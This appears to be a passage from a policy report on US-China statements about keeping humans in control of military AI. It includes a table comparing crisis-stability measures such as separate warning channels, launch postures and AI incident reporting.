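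The two governments described the understanding differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's words alongside the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. The American version did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough. An encounter between two underwater vehicles might not count as major, even though it could start a crisis.

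Trump told reporters after the trip that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what they would be or when they would take effect. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the two men had also met Putin and that the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that American and Chinese officials would hold their next AI dialogue on 27 November.

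### The choices compared

The table gives the status of each choice in late 2026. "Alone" means a country would gain some benefit even if its rival did nothing.

| Choice | Effect on time | Main cost or risk | Works alone? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record a human judgment first | Adds seconds to assessment, but makes deliberation more independent | People may cling to a bad first idea | Yes | Tested in civilian experiments |
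| Show doubt and dissent | Adds some assessment time and helps leaders question advice | Leaders may pick the view they prefer | Yes | Tested in civilian experiments; the Pentagon wants confidence scores on alerts |
| Keep warning channels separate | Prevents some false crises | Higher cost and more conflicting reports | Yes | The United States has separate sensors but wants to merge more of their data |
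| Let software delay but not act | Adds assessment time and prevents some false crises | It may hold up a real warning | Yes | A proposal for missile warning |
| Set pauses and boundaries for autonomous weapons | Lengthens the crisis window | Less freedom near a rival's forces | Partly | A Pentagon directive since 2023; shared rules remain a proposal |
| Retaliate only after an attack | Removes the missile-flight deadline | Silo missiles may be lost, and command must survive | Yes, against a country's own false alarms | Britain has a slower posture; the United States and Russia can launch on warning |
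| Keep humans in control of launch | Protects no particular amount of time | Rivals cannot easily verify it | Yes, against a country's own automatic launch | Mostly nonbinding national and joint statements |
| Report AI incidents to a rival | Shortens the search for who acted and why | May reveal secrets or carry false explanations | No | Agreed in September 2026, with key rules still unpublished |
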